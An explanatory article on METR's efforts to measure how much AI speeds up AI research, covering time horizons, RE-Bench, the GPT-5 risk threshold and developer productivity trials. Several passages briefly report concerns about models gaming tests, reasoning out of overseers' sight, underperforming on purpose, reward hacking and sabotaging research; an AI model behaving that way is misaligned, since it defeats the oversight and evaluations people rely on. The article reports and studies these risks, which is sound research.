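# METR on measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

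## Why METR treats faster AI research as a sign of danger

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems for abilities that could lead to catastrophe. It mostly tests AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer. They write code, run it, read the result and try again. METR studies these agents to learn whether their developers "are on track to lose control of them". Since 2024 it has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI models. It called this work a top priority in its *Progress Report* (2025).

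METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. According to posts on METR's *Updates* page, the team planned its departure in September 2023 and took its present name that December. It runs on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it significant free use of their models.

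METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It wrote its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Separately from its official research, METR publishes *Notes*, rough updates by named staff that may not reflect the organisation's view.

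### From faster research to less time for safeguards

METR set out its official position in its *Response to Request for Information*, submitted to the US government in March 2025, and named two dangers. Automated research could let AI improve faster than developers can safely manage, so that they lose effective control over it. A hostile state or group could also steal or copy an automated researcher and use it to build AI systems designed for harm, which would push everyone else into hurried decisions.

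METR researcher David Rein described the first danger in more detail in a September 2025 interview, published as *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). Rein said that, at least at the time, METR was most concerned about a rapid acceleration of AI progress. A model might understand its tests well enough to game them, or reason in ways its overseers cannot see, and a company advancing quickly might not notice in time. Power could also become concentrated in a single organisation very quickly.

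The argument has several steps, and any of them can fail. It begins with *capability*, which is what an AI system can do on a test without human help. In its letter, METR reported that agents had matched the 37th percentile of human experts on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. Treating a score like that as evidence of useful research ability assumes that the tests cover the skills the job requires. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that they might not. If improving AI takes five skills, there is a huge difference between an AI that has four of them and one that has all five. Rein thought the concern was legitimate and hoped that a varied set of tasks would cover enough of the skills.

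*Uplift* is how much more or faster a person works with AI than without it. An agent that passes tests may still save its user little time, because someone has to specify the task and check the result. A gain in one activity also shrinks when spread over a whole job. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI doubles coding speed. A day's work then takes 0.6 of a day for everything else and 0.2 for coding, so total output rises by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. If AI made coding instantaneous, the factor would still be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67. METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes in a personal analysis, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that faster coding can't raise output past this kind of ceiling when the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. The calculation assumes that the researcher keeps to the same mix of work. In practice, when code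 is easier to produce, people take on projects they would otherwise have skipped, and those may be worth less than the hours saved would suggest.

*Acceleration* is the rate at which models improve now divided by the rate in an earlier period. It depends on more than researchers' output, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas (experiment compute), and models also improve when companies train them on more chips. In a hypothetical example, 1% more research output speeds up algorithmic progress by only 0.5%, because experiments still have to wait for the same machines. Better algorithms supply half of all improvement in models, and bigger training runs supply the rest. An uplift of 1.25 then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.12 (the square root of 1.25), and models improve about 1.06 times as fast as before. Rein allowed for a much more extreme case,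 in which AI multiplies the available research talent by several orders of magnitude but compute and data still limit progress.

All this describes a single gain. METR's larger fear is a loop, in which better models do better research and so produce better models. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid AI progress that feeds on itself in this way. People often assume that it must follow from *full automation*, the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research without human researchers. It need not, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists. (Their own definition of an explosion is stricter: capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.)

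Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability, C. Two effects decide whether progress can speed up with no extra people or chips. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also make more capable models, which help to find further algorithms. The paper expresses each effect as an elasticity, ε, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Writing Ȧ for the flow of new improvements, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

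ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

When algorithms get 1% better, the flow of new improvements has to rise by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find, so the loop through AI capabilities has to make up the difference. Full automation would remove the shortage of human labour, but it would not make ideas easier to find, and a shortage of experiment compute or data could still weaken the loop.

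Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently below the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to reach the threshold. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, though it has grown recently. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the calibration very loose. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

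Faster AI research can be dangerous even before the research is fully automated. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before full automation, which could add to the same threat.

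Faster AI research could also cause harm by leaving less time to build safeguards. When METR (2025) introduced a survey of forecasters, it noted that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Even if research only tripled in speed, a safeguard that took a year to build would have to work on models three years of progress, at the old pace, ahead of those its designers started with. This assumes that work on safeguards doesn't speed up too, and it may well do so. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI could also speed up safety research, and that agents leave logs and other records that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But they add that safety might lag because it is harder to measure than capability, and so perhaps harder to accelerate. There is little evidence either way.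 They want companies to find out, among other things, whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps other teams.

### A tenfold speed-up as the line for GPT-5

METR applied this reasoning in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, by setting a risk threshold of a more than tenfold speedup for AI researchers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to reach that threshold. METR thought this was true "with some margin", enough to cover a further improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, to GPT-5.

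METR based this conclusion on three grounds. First, GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes in half of its attempts, was about 2 hours 15 minutes, against 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. That was in line with the existing trend and, in METR's judgement, far short of what a tenfold speed-up would require. Second, METR read samples of the model's reasoning and found limited evidence that it was underperforming on purpose. Third, OpenAI supplied background information that gave no new cause for concern. None of this measures how fast anyone worked with GPT-5. METR inferred a limit on uplift from a test of capability, and that inference can fail because of how developers spend their working day.

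METR defended the inference more fully three months later, in the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It defined the threshold as a speed-up of more than ten times over researchers with no AI assistance, "or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion". METR argued that a tenfold gain would need close to full automation of engineering, with minimal oversight. As in the coding example, if reading and correcting an agent's code takes a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the gain cannot exceed ten. METR added that agents do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability.

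That is a decent argument that tenfold was out of reach in 2025, but weaker support for setting the threshold there. A company whose researchers worked four or five times as fast would stay below it, and METR's own objection to Anthropic was that a lot can happen before full automation. Rein offered a different rule of thumb, a time horizon of about 40 hours, at which people could plausibly delegate weeks of work to an AI. Rein was less sure even of this after METR's trial with software developers, who took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

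Timing was another weakness, as METR itself pointed out. If METR had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access, because a company can use a model internally, and thieves can steal it, before release. METR had made the same argument about AI models in general in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

### What forecasters expected

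In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on how likely a large acceleration is and what it would do. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had earned the title through accurate predictions on general questions.

The survey defined a threefold acceleration in terms of effective compute, which combines the effects of bigger training runs and better algorithms. Doubling the training compute and using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance quadruples effective compute. METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

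METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' estimate barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Superhuman scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have changed neither group's estimate much, since many participants already expected AI to reach the top of that test by 2027. If specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

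The two groups disagreed widely about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, using measures such as a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected enormous changes from it. The superforecasters were split on this, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would limit the effects. So the participants could nearly agree on METR's claim that automation might bring fast progress and still disagree about whether fast progress would bring disaster.

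METR called the results only suggestive, because it had eighteen participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It also said that its eight experts, one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, did not represent the field.

### Why benchmarks may miss what happens inside companies

METR's threshold and its pilot both rely on test results, real or hypothetical. Chan and colleagues think such results are a poor guide to how far companies have automated their research. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. Real projects have vaguer aims and messier feedback, run for longer, and need coordination with other projects. Benchmarks also usually test an agent by itself, although companies use agents alongside people. Some benchmark questions come from public sources that may have leaked into training data. An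 observer can therefore infer from a rising score that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

They keep benchmarks as the first of fourteen metrics. The others cover daily practice inside companies, the pace of progress, and oversight, meaning people's understanding of the research process and their informed control over it.

| Metric | What it records | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
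| 1. AI R&D evaluations | AI scores on research tasks | Automation, progress |
| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's checks catch | Oversight |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency of models to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Oversight |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Automation, progress |
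| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own reports of AI use and productivity gains | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as what to train or release | Automation, oversight |
| 8. Time allocation | How researchers divide their hours | Automation, oversight |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-made code and analysis with defects | Oversight |
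| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Oversight |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance of researchers | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 12. Compute distribution | How a company divides its computing power among activities | Automation |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of AI R&D spending | Automation |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each requires | Automation, oversight |

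No single measure tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work increase, that is more worrying than either change alone. Outsiders can run benchmarks and estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. The companies hold the time logs, incident records and permission lists, some of which are sensitive enough that Chan and colleagues suggest governments set up confidential reporting systems.

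## What AI agents can do alone: RE-Bench and time horizons

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench (the Research Engineering Benchmark), its first direct comparison of AI agents with human AI researchers. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues reasoned that if agents do much worse than human experts who have the same time and equipment, they probably can't automate those experts' work. But an agent could match the experts on RE-Bench and still fail at their jobs, because real research is much less tidy than a benchmark.

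RE-Bench has seven environments, each a self-contained engineering problem. The participant, human or AI, receives a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six high-end H100 chips, and a way to score each attempt at improving it. In "Optimize a Kernel", for example, the participant must write a fast program (a kernel) that computes running totals over a very long series of numbers on one of these chips. The score is the logarithm of the time the program takes.

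Because the environments have different units, METR rescales every result so that the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting kernel took 8 seconds and the reference kernel 2 seconds. A kernel that took 4 seconds would score 0.5, because it is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. A kernel faster than the reference would score above 1. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

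The best agents, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts when each side had two hours per environment. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. For the 32-hour expert score, METR took the best result from several separate attempts by different people, and it let agents divide their time in the same way.

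The ranking changed because agents and people used their time differently. Agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On one problem, both models wrote kernels that ran faster than any produced by the nine human experts who worked on it. In two hours an agent can make many guesses, while a person may spend much of that time reading the code and waiting for a first experiment. Given longer, people build on what they have learned, and they gained more from the extra time than the agents of 2024 did.

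### How METR calculates a time horizon

Seven problems of roughly a day each could not track models over many years, since early models would fail them all and later ones would pass them all. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which covers a much wider range and which METR later reported for GPT-5. The time horizon reflects how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

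METR first times people doing the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

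Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a good score without doing the work as intended. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

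GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figure for its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.57. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.57 gives 2.43, and halving 137 minutes that many times leaves about 25 minutes. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task.

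Time horizons are much shorter at high reliability. If the curve held up to 99% reliability, GPT-5's horizon at that level would be only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is a useful guide to how hard an agent will find a task, but other factors clearly matter too.

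### From seven months to under four

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model they studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours, which is 200 times as long, would take between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years. They therefore forecast that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real software work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* forecasts more loosely that in under a decade, if recent trends hold, agents may match people on challenging research projects lasting months.

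In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and new software for running them. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the original series, and the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days (about six and a half months), but for models released since 2023 it was a little over four months.

METR released a second set of tasks that November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about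 a working week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed more, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

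Treating all doublings as equal is also a problem because tasks may not get steadily harder with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have reflected this easier range, but that would not explain why growth remained fast at longer lengths.

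### When the tests run out

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The next month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on a personal blog, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast less than two months after making it, and guessed instead that the record would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

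The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, or about three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the interval was too wide to distinguish a model from its successor a year later.

The interval was so wide because the model had saturated the test, meaning it had succeeded on too many of the tasks. METR can locate the 50% point accurately when an agent passes many tasks a little below its horizon and fails many a little above it. The test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, so there were few failures to show where its ability ended. The times humans would need for many of the longest tasks were also guessed rather than measured. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but thought the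 successes were enough to show that the old forecast was too low.

METR (2026) said in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was "now nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has had to rely on other evidence. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the AI R&D abilities of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It mainly used information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and background evidence on earlier models. METR ran only a few tests of its own, including one in which the model was asked to conduct open-ended research and write a report, and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.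 This approach draws on more kinds of evidence than a single time horizon, but it makes METR more dependent on the company whose model it is assessing.

### Tests of judgement

Longer programming tasks would still leave some gaps. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If models improve quickly at checkable work and slowly at the rest, a time horizon based on checkable tasks will exaggerate their progress towards automating research.

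METR's November 2026 update included tests of this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

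The first task is similar to METR's own work, and so to part of what an automated AI researcher would need to do. But many capable people would also fail to design an evaluation that METR wanted to use, so a score of zero doesn't show how far behind people the models are. The philosophy test includes a human comparison but is less relevant to AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

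These results make Filan's worry about missing skills more concrete. An agent could work for the equivalent of a week on a problem someone else chose and still be bad at choosing problems itself.

### Tidy tasks and real work

The best-known criticism of time horizons is that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes a chart that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share constantly, often implying that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The tasks behind the chart have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, but an employee may have to work out what a colleague wants, or choose between solutions that all pass the tests.

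METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need less time. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do an experienced employee's day of work.

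METR's defence is that when it studied other fields, it found very different horizons but similar exponential growth. If that holds for messy work too, a low horizon today only means that AI will be able to do such work later.

The writer Ramez Naam challenged both the level and the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's results using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. With an estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177, which implies real-world 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

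Another OpenAI figure allows a rough check of Naam's factor of 133. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If the agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, METR's figure of a working week would be nearly twenty times as long. So the gap is real and very large, but much of Naam's factor comes from using the 80% level and from comparing OpenAI's agents with a frontier estimate instead of with the same models.

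The two OpenAI figures are also consistent only if success inside the company falls more slowly with task length (a β of about 0.4) than it did for GPT-5 on METR's tests. That would make sense if agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information about the project. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

Naam's ratios start from other people's extrapolations, so they don't test METR's measured horizons. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it. The more serious challenge to METR is the claim that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than its trend would predict. METR's defence fails if AI performance on messy work is improving more slowly, and not just from a lower base, but four months of data from one company is too little to settle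 whether it is.

OpenAI's announcements show how much an agent's time horizon depends on the required success rate. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon. Cotra had noticed a similar spread in March, when agents already seemed able to complete extremely well-specified projects that would take a person more than 100 hours, such as writing a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run).

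### What long horizons imply for self-improvement

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, roughly the 40-hour threshold that David Rein gave in the interview with Filan for delegating weeks of work. But evidence from inside OpenAI suggests its researchers can't yet delegate nearly that much. An agent can reach a 40-hour horizon on tidy tasks well before anyone can trust it with a real research project.

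AI might not need a horizon of several years to take over research that takes people several years. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job among several workers, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Once agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some could act as managers and assign pieces to others, and together they might make continuous progress on projects of any size.

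Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a long project benefit from a shared understanding that they never completely write down. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would, and Cotra thinks the approach might work for surprisingly many software projects.

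## How much AI speeds up the people who use it

Time horizons describe agents working alone. To find out how much AI speeds up people, METR ran a randomised controlled trial with software developers in early 2025. Assigning the treatment by chance lets researchers attribute differences in outcome to it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI tools had made the developers slower. The tools dated from February to June 2025 and were mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is a poor guide to how today's agents affect their users' speed.

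### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

The sixteen developers worked on open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had typically contributed to them for about five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI would be allowed on each task. The developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

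Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't respond to having AI by picking different jobs or splitting one job into several. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. METR measured the change in time instead:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The estimate was +19%, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39% (METR, 2026). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and METR corrected for this.

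Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. The evidence that the developers misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself. Even if AI increased their time by only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, their estimate afterwards was off by 22 percentage points.

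Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the code behind LessWrong describes losing some of the gains to repeatedly fixing the same minor violations of coding conventions.

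The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they could have avoided much of the slowdown had they known when using it would take longer. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI among five likely causes, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort and may have accepted a slower pace in return, though the evidence for that is unclear. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown.

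### Why better agents may not save time at first

METR warned readers not to conclude that AI rarely helps developers. Few people know the code they work on as well as these developers did, and AI might save a lot of time in a small new project or an unfamiliar one. METR also expected that more reliable models, or more skilful use of existing ones, could speed up even these developers.

The slowdown is compatible with the rapid growth in time horizons. METR had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the same projects. But it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

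A capable agent can still waste a developer's time. In a hypothetical case, a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and the developer starts again by hand whenever it fails, the average time is 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes, which is 10% longer than working without AI. At a 70% success rate, the average falls to 48 minutes, a saving of 20%. The agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than half the time.

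### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data were too unreliable to answer the question. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the rest of the developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

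AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates mean that the two groups worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, though neither interval rules out zero effect. The intervals also overlap too much to tell whether the new recruits gained less than the returning developers. METR's explanation of the first result might suggest that they would gain more, since some of them worked on younger projects.

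The main problem was selection effects, biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. By late 2025 many more developers were using coding agents, and a growing share refused to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI, and it probably understated the speed-up.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had also kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A few such omissions can make the measured saving much smaller. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts four of them to nine hours each and the fifth to one. Total time falls from 50 hours to 37, or by 26%. If the developer withholds the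 fifth task, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by declining to take part or withholding a task. That probably made both kinds of selection worse and lowered the estimate further. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the tasks that were slowest by hand, the no-AI tasks they did finish would be quicker than typical, and the estimate would again understate AI's benefit.

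Running several agents at once could bias the measured speed-up in either direction. If a developer supervises two agents for an hour, finishes both tasks and records an hour for each, the trial counts two hours of work instead of one and understates the speed-up. If a developer records the time spent giving instructions but forgets the time spent checking the results, the trial overstates the speed-up. Differences in quality could also bias the result either way, because some developers said that the finished work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

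METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds. It thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In its progress report for the same month, METR made a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". The intervals alone don't establish that, so the claim depends on the selection argument, which assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. The first trial gave good reason to doubt their judgement, though a developer would have to be very wrong to mistake a 20-hour job for a two-hour one. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown.

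### Hours saved and value gained

Even perfect timing would not show how much more useful work people do, because AI changes what they choose to work on. METR calls this task substitution. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) separated three quantities:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time that the work people did before AI would take without it, divided by the time it takes with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the work people choose once they have AI.
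- **Uplift in value** is the value of what they produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before.

One of METR's examples, scaled here to a ten-hour day, shows how much these can differ. A software engineer writes documents and code changes, and writes the code changes five times as fast with AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time per code change | 5 hours | 1 hour |
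| Work chosen for the day | 5 documents, 1 code change | 5 documents, 5 code changes |

The old day's work would take 5 + 1 = 6 hours with AI instead of 10, so uplift on old tasks is 10/6, or about 1.67. The new day's work would take 5 + 25 = 30 hours without AI instead of 10, so uplift on new tasks is 30/10, or 3.

To calculate uplift in value, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so more of one is worth less without more of the other. The value of the engineer's output rises from √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.24 to √(5 × 5) = 5, a factor of about 2.24, even though the engineer could truthfully claim to have done three days' work in one.

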